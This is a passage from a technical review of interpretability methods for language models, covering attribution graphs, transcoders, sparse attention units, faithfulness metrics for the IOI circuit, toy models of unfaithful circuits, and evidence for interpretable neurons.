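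*HeadVis* also revises the description of the head involved. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activate it most strongly. The head appears to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, in dialogues and sentiment-labelling tasks as well as in multiple choice. Their best guess is that this is a single general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced and have examined only a handful of examples.

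Another head shows why a few examples are not enough. Haiku splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and this head attends from the second piece to the first. The QK attributions suggest that it does so for any year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit the attributions had not revealed.

The most useful finding from the July 2025 work may be that Haiku has two sets of heads, one that attends when a noun and a property fit together and one that attends when they clash. The team found them by asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow, then whether it is red. They had expected it to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question. When they replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads, Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help Haiku judge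 whether 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without calculating the sum first.

In the original kind of graph, the two banana questions would be hard to tell apart. The features that lead to "Yes" and "No" both get much of their input from generic features on the word "banana", and the important difference is which attention heads carry that input.

### Sparse attention units

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained an interpretable substitute for the attention layers, an approach that Anthropic had set aside. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call it Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. It addresses a problem like the one that transcoders address in MLP layers. An attention head may do several unrelated jobs or share one job with other heads. About a quarter of the units that Lorsa learned were spread over more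 than one of the model's own heads.

Lorsa replaces a layer's few heads with thousands of smaller ones. For the small model Pythia-160M, it has about 6,000 units per layer in place of 12 heads, with 64 active at each token. Each unit reads a single direction from earlier tokens and writes a single direction at the current one. Its activity at token i is

z_i = Σ over j of A_ij · (w · x_j),

where A_ij is the unit's attention from token i to an earlier token j, x_j is the residual stream there, and w is the direction the unit reads. The terms of the sum show which tokens the activity came from. Units share their QK weights in groups, because the substitute performed worse when the team gave each unit a much simpler QK circuit of its own.

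One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you". Query-side features for the current token, such as "thank", interact with key-side features for a "you" that follows the same token. The unit then reads "you" and promotes it as the next word. This is the standard induction match, expressed in readable features, without the intermediate step through meaning that appeared in Haiku. The original model divides this job almost equally between two induction heads.

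The explanation is clear but covers only one word. Other units perform induction for "ve", for last names or for Italian text. Elhage and colleagues admired induction because it worked regardless of the words involved, but here it is split into special cases, much as greater-than was under the cross-layer transcoder. The shared QK weights may preserve some of that generality. Testing the model on random strings would show whether the units still work together as one mechanism on unfamiliar tokens.

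According to the project notes for *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026 to form complete replacement models, which substitute interpretable components for both attention and MLP layers. The redrawn Dallas graph on Neuronpedia was made with these models. Such a graph could in principle show the whole induction circuit, from the unit that marks "Sally" as following "Aunt" to the unit that finds that mark.

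The public demonstration doesn't settle whether it does, because Lin and colleagues gave no replacement or completeness scores for the Dallas graph. Those scores matter here because Kamath and colleagues had abandoned attention substitutes when their errors accumulated. The obvious next step is to run the "Aunt Sally" sentence on Qwen3-1.7B and check how much of the path goes through error nodes.

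Another option is to change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention between tokens (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025). The resulting model uses 0.22% of the possible connections, and its prediction loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. On a copying task that relies on induction, 9 heads account for 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model.

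Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads carry most of the effect from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the ordinary one. The researchers describe their result as agreeing with Anthropic's, although the "opposite" features mainly affect the key side in sparse GPT-2 and act on the query side in Haiku. The two models may do the task differently. The extra training may also have changed how GPT-2 does it, since two models can predict text equally well by different means. The simpler circuit therefore explains the retrained model, but not necessarily the original.

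These extensions have not yet displaced the original method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes circuit tracing as a method that replaces the MLP layers and keeps the model's own attention. In February, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, and they proposed a way to split the joint query-key space into interpretable parts.

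## What counts as evidence for a circuit

Attention features and better transcoders make attribution graphs more complete, but a complete graph can still be wrong about how the model works. Researchers discuss this problem as one of faithfulness, a term with two meanings. In the IOI paper, a circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. In the Claude papers, a replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original, which matching the original's performance does not guarantee.

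### The IOI criteria

Wang and colleagues scored a circuit C by knocking out everything else in GPT-2 small and measuring the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. They wrote this score as F(C). For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56. They set three criteria for a good circuit, in which C∖K means the circuit without a set of parts K:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For the 26 heads it is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's performance.
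- Completeness: the circuit and the model should remain similar when researchers damage both in the same way. For every set K of parts of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.
- Minimality: every part should matter. For each part v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K clearly changes the circuit's score.

Faithfulness isn't enough. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each do the task alone, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. Knocking out that circuit reveals the mistake, because the model still succeeds with no part of the researcher's circuit left. This is a practical concern in GPT-2, where backup name movers take over when the main name movers are knocked out.

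The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could not test completeness on all of them. The gaps were small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the subsets with large gaps mix heads from several classes in no obvious pattern. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, though some changed it by little more.

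A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers shows that faithfulness alone is weak evidence. Its score was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46. But the simpler circuit failed the random and class-by-class knockout tests that the full circuit had passed, which showed that it was incomplete.

### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% also depends on how researchers "remove" a part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices they make: how finely to divide the model, whether to cut a part's whole output or only one of its connections, what value to put in its place, which token positions to change, whether to break a working run or repair a broken one, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier papers it compares made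 all six choices the same way.

They then rescored the IOI circuit using other ablation methods. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Substituting values from a single unrelated prompt, instead of an average over many, lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The method that best fits the original hypothesis, cutting connections at the specified positions, gave a median well above 100%, which means that by this measure the circuit alone produces a stronger preference for the right name than the whole model does.

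The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether you average before or after computing the percentages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got a much higher score from the real data when they reversed the order. The score also varied greatly between prompts, so the circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. A few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

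The right way to ablate a connection depends on what counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of them calculates, at each position, what share of the characters so far are "x". An attention head in it needs the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection that carries this information to zero makes the program fail, so the connection looks essential. Substituting the value from another input changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary. Both results are right, but only zeroing includes working out the positions as part of the task. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had failed to fully recover the known answer, but they recovered it perfectly once the search and the answer used the same kind of ablation.

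A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the researchers say how they measured it. The IOI account holds up fairly well against this criticism because some of its evidence doesn't depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. For example, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the name movers' OV matrices. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

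### One prompt or a whole task

The IOI circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 small completes any sentence from 15 templates, whereas an attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. The difference is like that between a program and a log of one run. If a log shows that a program received 3 and 4 and returned 7, the program may have added the numbers or looked up a stored answer, and someone has to run it on other inputs to find out which.

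| | IOI circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Average behaviour on 15 templates | One answer to one prompt |
| Do the parts suffice? | Researchers knock out everything else and measure what remains | Researchers calculate how much influence passes through error nodes |
| Is something missing? | Researchers search for knockouts that affect the circuit and the model differently | Error nodes show part of what is missing |
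| Does the model use the parts? | Researchers knock out heads and patch paths | Researchers suppress, boost or swap groups of features |

An average over a task can combine prompts that the model handles in different ways, and the spread Miller and colleagues found suggests this may be happening with IOI. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) therefore trace circuits for individual prompts, and treat explaining why each attention head attends where it does as a crucial part of the work. But a trace of a single prompt may show something peculiar to that prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues count as a shortcoming of their own method. Their long-term goal is a circuit whose parts and connections are interpretable and hold on every input.

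The main obstacle is interference weights between features that share the residual stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding these weights was their primary reason for studying attribution graphs.

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives an example from a one-layer transformer. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight can only make predictions worse, and other paths normally override it.

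The researchers estimated how much each weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs affects the predictions. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.01 nats. But the weights that help the model still outnumber the original transformer's parameters. A full description of even this tiny model would therefore be very long, so it is understandable that researchers trace larger models one prompt at a time. They then have to test more prompts to support any general claim.

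### How well the graphs predict the original

Lindsey and colleagues use attribution graphs to form hypotheses about Haiku, then test them by intervening in Haiku itself. These tests should succeed more often the more closely the replacement model resembles the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured that resemblance in several ways, mostly on the small model 18L.

The replacement model's top token matched 18L's on 50% of a filtered set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took the prompts from ordinary text but, to exclude trivial cases, kept only those on which 18L was right and less than 80% confident. The match on unfiltered text could therefore well be higher. However, matching the top token is only evidence about outputs.

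Ameisen and colleagues ran two further tests of whether influence in the graph predicts the effects of ablation in the original model. In one, they ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts. A feature's influence predicted how much the output changed better than its direct edge to the output did, and both did better than the feature's activity. In the other, they took pairs of features and compared the first feature's influence on the second with the drop in the second's activity when they ablated the first. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.72.

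This is good evidence that the graphs identify the connections that matter, with some qualifications. The comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether one feature promotes or suppresses another. Because it uses a rank correlation, it doesn't test the sizes of effects either. The ablations covered the ablated feature's layer and the next two, where the method forces direct effects to agree with the graph, so some of the 0.72 correlation may come from feature pairs for which the graph and the ablation could hardly have disagreed.

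The most demanding test was to make the same change in 18L and in its local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compare the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length, so at this layer the effect in the replacement model was about the right size but somewhat off in direction.

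After that, the errors compound. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes much of the error in size, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. The error nodes probably contribute too, because they stay constant when the corresponding part of the original model would change.

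Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better than smaller ones but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so researchers can't assume that a more accurate transcoder is also more faithful. PLTs were about as accurate as CLTs on direction. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers.

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level" but need to become much more faithful. That seems fair. A short chain of features in nearby layers deserves more trust than a long chain, and the exact weight of an edge deserves little trust.

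### Weak points in the interventions

The case studies rely on constrained patching, which holds the altered MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, so direct effects inside that range automatically agree with the graph. If a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the answer, then suppressing A tests only the effects on C and on the answer.

A variant called iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range, so the knock-on effects appear there too. But it uses the transcoder to recalculate them, so it is less useful for testing whether the transcoder is right.

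Constrained patching also requires researchers to choose the layer where the patched range ends. If the range covered every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed in advance, and the experiment would not test how the original model responds. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried many end layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The largest of many measurements overstates the typical effect, and this search would find a largest effect even for an irrelevant feature. A fair control would run the same search on random features.

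The effects across the whole series of layers are more informative than the peak effect alone. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and later. The graph therefore predicts that the effect of suppressing them will level off before layer 13, then shrink as the fixed range begins to cover the features they act through. An irrelevant feature is unlikely to produce that pattern.

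Another weakness is the strength of the interventions. Simply setting a feature to zero often changes little, so researchers reverse its sign or multiply it by −2, −5 or even −20. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the rest continues to work after an ablation. A rough calculation shows what this implies. If a group of features carries a share s of some signal and researchers multiply its activity by m, the remaining signal is

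m·s + (1 − s),

which is zero when m = −(1 − s)/s. A factor of −1 is enough if the features carry half the signal, and a factor of −2 if they carry a third. If it takes −20, they carry about 5%. Real models aren't this linear, and an answer may change before the signal reaches zero. Still, the strength a researcher needs is itself evidence about how much of the mechanism the graph has found. By this measure the Texas features account for much more of their case than the "known answer" features do of theirs.

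The hand-made supernodes are harder to defend with numbers because nobody has measured how much the results depend on the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense, but they give two conditions that anyone could check. The features in a group should generally promote one another, and their effects on later features should have the same sign. Two researchers could also group the features independently and compare results.

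The simplified diagrams have no scores, so the Claude cases have no counterpart to the IOI paper's 87%. Ameisen and colleagues suggest fixing this by comparing a family of similar prompts and setting aside the features that are active on all of them. The remaining features should be the interesting ones, and researchers could then measure how much of the answer they explain.

### Disclosure and blind tests

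In some respects the Claude papers set a better example than most earlier work. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before running the validation experiments. They also tried to choose their cases beforehand, which reduces the risk of keeping only those that passed. Their graphs include error nodes to show what remains unexplained. They also disclosed that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

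That last figure is an impression, as the researchers say, and they don't define "satisfying" or list the failures. But it means readers should treat the case studies as existence proofs, in the researchers' own words, and as a biased sample of what Haiku does. They show that Haiku can plan a rhyme or identify a state as a step toward naming its capital. Readers can't infer from them how often a graph of a new prompt will be useful, except that it will probably fail more often than it succeeds.

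*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], an image model that turns random noise into a picture in several steps. It replaced MLP layers with transcoders and froze attention, much as in the Claude work, but each of its graphs explains a single feature at one position and one step.

Judging whether a picture has changed as predicted takes more interpretation than checking whether "Austin" has become "Sacramento". For ten experiments, Mazur and colleagues therefore showed annotators pairs of images, one with the intervention and one without, and didn't tell them which was which. The annotators answered one question, choosing from answers fixed in advance. Five experiments had three annotators each, who agreed well (pairwise Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The other five had only one annotator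 each, and a vision-language model relabelled all ten experiments.

They also compared the graph with ways of choosing features that take less computation, allowing each the same number of features. In a test of overcoming the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour, features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than the target feature alone, and they destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they are active at the same time. This comparison shows whether the graph improves the choice of features, which the Haiku interventions mostly leave open. If a researcher picks "Texas" features from a graph and steers with them successfully, the graph may have helped, or any list of features active on Texan subjects might have worked as well.

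Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built around 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. Their search was exploratory, and they ran their main experiments on one model, though they repeated some on two others. But the design would transfer easily to language. For example, annotators could have judged Haiku's steered couplets, including the one that ended in "a timid hare", without knowing which word the researchers had injected.

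### Same outputs, different mechanism

Interventions matter so much because a transcoder can learn the right outputs by the wrong method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list. He thinks the field underestimated this risk when it moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A transcoder can give a false account of how a layer computes, whereas a poor autoencoder is at worst hard to use, because it describes only what the layer's activity contains.

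His example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number can do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A transcoder trained on random lists finds this solution. Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data, and the transcoder developed a feature that recognises this list and outputs it whole. The layer itself doesn't treat the list specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not.

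The sparsity penalty causes this memorisation, because memorising the repeated list takes only one active feature, while the faithful solution needs three. The two solutions give different outputs when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorising feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. It is correct on (1, 1, 1). If x₁ drops to 0.5, the true outputs are 0.5, 1 and 1, but this feature gives 0.5 for all three.

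To fix this, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match these responses as well as the outputs. The responses form the layer's Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes with each input. In the toy example, this requirement removed the memorising feature, though some other features were still slightly wrong. He describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in models that use superposition.

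Olah also gives a reason to hope that transcoders are faithful, which is that they replace a model one layer at a time and have to reproduce the true result after each layer. Two sorting programs with identical memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. Ameisen and colleagues likewise hoped that matching every layer would keep their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) faithful. But a CLT can match every layer without being faithful, because a feature in an early layer can write the later layers' results directly.

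### The Boolean toy model

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a network whose mechanism is known exactly, because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It has to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. It does so in two layers. The first layer detects each kind of difference:

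- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i = 1, so the answer is yes. If d is 1 instead, g becomes 0, the sum is only 1, and i = 0. The second layer depends on the first layer's results, because without e, f, g and h it would always output 0.

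A PLT trained on this network recovered both steps. The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer. The simplest feature of this kind would be

s = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3),

which is 1 on the example input and 0 on the other fifteen. Such a feature can write e = 1 and g = 1 into the first layer's output and i = 1 into the second's. Four of these features cover all the cases in which the answer is yes, and the trained CLT used four more for the rest.

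An attribution graph built from this CLT would show arrows to the answer directly from the inputs and none from the intermediate results. It would be wrong about whether the network works in steps, which is what a reader wants to know. An intervention would reveal the error, because the graph implies that blocking e and g on their way to the second layer makes no difference, but in the real network blocking them changes the answer to no.

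An unusual input can also expose it. If a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, then e = 2 and the real network gives i = 1, even though c and d are the same. The shortcut feature above gives ReLU(3 + 0 − 3) = 0, although it matches the real network on all sixteen training inputs.

The CLT's training loss encourages such shortcuts. The penalty on a feature depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas the lengths for four separate features would add up to 4. The tanh function further reduces the added penalty. An early feature that is already active can therefore write to later layers with almost no added penalty, while activating a new feature later adds more.

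### How far this affects the Claude cases

A lookup table can easily succeed on a network with only sixteen possible inputs, and nobody has shown that Haiku's CLT has the same fault. But the same paper reports signs of it in real language models. In one case, Gemma-2-2B continues the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". The PLT graph shows general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with some memorised knowledge of the licence, while the CLT graph shows almost pure memorisation. When the researchers suppressed the PLT's verb features on an invented licence, the model switched to forms such as "publishing". So the general mechanism seems real, and the CLT graph left it out. The PLT may still misrepresent other parts of the computation, since the true circuit is unknown.

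Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar disagreement on the Copenhagen prompt, where the CLT graph has shorter paths but lacks the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features. A shorter path is easier to read, and one missing feature is less likely to break it. But path length doesn't show whether the CLT has merged several rounds of amplification, which is harmless, or skipped a real step. Testing this would require blocking the signal between the layers in the original model. The answer should stay largely the same if the later layers only amplify the signal, but be wrong if they depend on an intermediate result.

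A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) tends to remove intermediate steps, so the steps in the Haiku graphs, such as "Texas" and the planned "rabbit", appeared despite this bias. Direct edges, such as the one from "Dallas" to "say Austin", deserve more suspicion because the CLT may have removed an intermediate step.

### More than one explanation that fits

More than one explanation may get a perfect score on every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

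Different algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then returns true if only the first condition holds. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then returns true if either condition holds. They give the same outputs but compute different intermediate values, so at most one of them should describe what a given network does.

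Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's usual strategies. In the first, they looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreted them, as the IOI paper does. Many circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error, and a single circuit often allowed several interpretations. In the second, they started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each intermediate result. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activity from a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. More than one algorithm passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could pass at several places in the network.

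The second result is more troubling for the Claude work, because swapping California for Texas is a test of the same general kind. Researchers do have far more ways to tell explanations apart in a language model, because they can vary the prompt endlessly, while XOR has only four inputs. No one knows whether more tests would rule out all but one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. Researchers can stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the model's behaviour or lets them control it. Alternatively, they can add stricter and more varied criteria. The right response depends on the purpose. Two explanations that lead to the same intervention are equally good for someone who only wants to change Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The choice between them matters to someone who wants to know how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, because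 explanations that match on every tested input can differ on the next one, as the lookup table did when a was 2.

Two accounts can differ without conflicting, though. Olah distinguishes mechanistic faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder that divides a circle of digits into ten features may describe the true mechanism clumsily, which makes it harder to understand but doesn't mislead. He considers this a less serious problem than unfaithfulness.

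### Checks for a new graph

A reader who meets a new attribution graph can ask for the following, roughly in order of cost:

- **The search.** The researchers should say how many prompts they tried, how they chose this one, and how many graphs they discarded and why.
- **The scores.** They should give replacement and completeness scores for the full graph, the pruned graph and the diagram. A high score for the first says little about the last.
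- **The order of work.** Labels, groups and predictions should come before the interventions. If someone has to judge the results, that person shouldn't know which outputs are which.
- **The distant effects.** Changes in the answer and in features several steps away count for more than changes in the next box, which the method may guarantee.
- **The full range of settings.** The researchers should show every layer they tried and several strengths, including plain ablation. A result that appears at only one layer and at twenty times the normal activity is weak.
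- **A control.** Random features, or features chosen without the graph, should go through the same procedure. Hanna and Ameisen did this when they boosted random features in their test of "a" and "an".
- **A specific prediction.** Replacing one feature with another should produce a particular new answer, preferably on prompts that played no part in building the graph.
- **The attention.** If the answer depends on where the model looks, the graph needs something like the QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues.
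- **A second method.** A PLT graph of the same prompt, or one made from the model's own neurons as Arora and colleagues did for Dallas, can show whether the steps depend on the choice of transcoder. Where two graphs disagree about a step, the researchers should block that step in the original model and see whether the answer changes.

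## Whether the circuits appear without a replacement model

The main worry about transcoders is that they may reach the right outputs by different steps from the model's. A graph built from the model's own neurons avoids this problem, but researchers trained transcoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to interpret. Anthropic researchers concluded in a 2023 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still describes neurons as densely entangled.

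Early measurements supported this view. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the 2023 paper's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the human rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project he had started at OpenAI found that year that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoders by building replacement models from only the most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the transcoders were better at reconstructing the MLP outputs and matching the original model's predictions. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison left out the obvious alternative of ranking neurons by their effect on the answer instead of by how active they were.

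### Tracing Dallas through Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues made two changes to earlier methods of building circuits from neurons. The first was to use the activations inside an MLP layer, before the output matrix mixes them, whereas earlier work had often used the coordinates of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each activation comes from its own nonlinear function, which makes training more likely to give it a meaning by itself. On a test of subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", this change made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

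They also changed how they scored a neuron's importance. Their method, RelP, freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of the MLP nonlinearity, then computes

score = activation × gradient of the answer's logit with respect to that activation.

Each of Llama's gated neurons multiplies two totals that both depend on the input. If the totals are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each total by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Without a correction, every gated layer on a path would double the credit, so RelP halves the gradient at these points.

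To test a circuit C, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages and measured the logit gap m between the right verb and the wrong one:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect score, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the preference for the right verb. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. That is a strong result for neurons, but the comparison did not include cross-layer transcoders, so it doesn't directly reverse the one from 2025.

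For the Dallas question, a neuron was kept if it accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five likeliest tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons met this threshold, including the 23 that fell into Haiku's six groups.

The interventions multiplied each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, Llama still named state capitals, but of other states. They chose one factor per group for the published diagram, so the result shows what each group can do but gives little evidence of how strongly it normally acts.

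The match with Haiku is not fully independent, because the researchers already knew Haiku's six groups when they picked the 23 neurons. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The other 234 neurons also had some effect on the answer, but the diagram doesn't show what they do. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They had also removed 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced and seemed to carry no task-specific information.

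### Addition and antonyms

Arora and colleagues replicated the Dallas case in the main text and two more of the 2025 cases in an appendix. For addition, they ran all 10,000 problems and looked for neurons whose scores separated sums with a given last digit from all other sums. They measured the separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sum with that digit scores higher than a randomly chosen sum without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 or 1 indicates a useful neuron. For each last digit, at least one neuron had an AUROC of 0.9 or above, or 0.1 or below.

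The best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999. Its automatic description mentions the word "and" before lists, so someone who relied on the descriptions would have missed it. Ameisen and colleagues made the same mistake with their lookup features before they drew operand plots.

As a control, the team searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found only two, one for 2 and one for 5. Both numbers divide 10, and both are periods of the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the rough size of the sum instead.

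These results support the claim that Haiku handles the last digit and the rough size of a sum separately. They don't test the disputed lookup step, because the team searched for properties of the sum, not for combinations of operand digits such as "_6 + _9". A search labelled by the last digits of both operands would show whether Llama has neurons for these combinations.

The antonym case used 54 prompts, covering six words in each of nine languages. The team found hundreds of neurons tied to a language and tens tied to a concept such as "hot" or an attribute such as temperature. No single neuron represented the relation "opposite of". That fits what Kamath and colleagues later found, that attention heads do much of the reversing in Haiku, since a search through MLP neurons would miss their contribution.

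### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

A gated neuron contributes

a · w, where a = SiLU(g) · u,

to the residual stream. The totals g and u depend on the input, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and w is a vector that training fixes. Because a can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the residual stream towards w or away from it. Researchers often treat these two signs, or poles, as separate units.

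A researcher can interpret a neuron by asking which texts make its activation *a* large, or which concept its output vector *w* adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a neuron for which the two answers differ widely. This neuron, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, adds "John" when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mix of unrelated topics if judged by its inputs, although its output has a single function.

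Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which translates a model's internal activity into concepts by averaging Jacobians over many token positions. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute gradients noisy enough to corrupt the average, so the readings are imperfect.

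Shone and Dunlap also tested how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, a pattern that had led researchers to think facts were unreadable. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it through several interpretable paths. This looks much like Haiku's two routes from Dallas to Austin.

Cammarata goes further and argues that even the seemingly unrelated inputs are usually connected. He proposes that a neuron develops new responses from earlier ones during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it an arbitrary mixture.

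He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. His team doesn't yet understand another 2–4%. He warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation has to be before you ignore it, and on what you count as one thing. His strongest evidence may come from the vision model InceptionV1. He retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix concepts, these improvements should not have helped so much.

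*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tests a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers say some are genuinely polysemantic.

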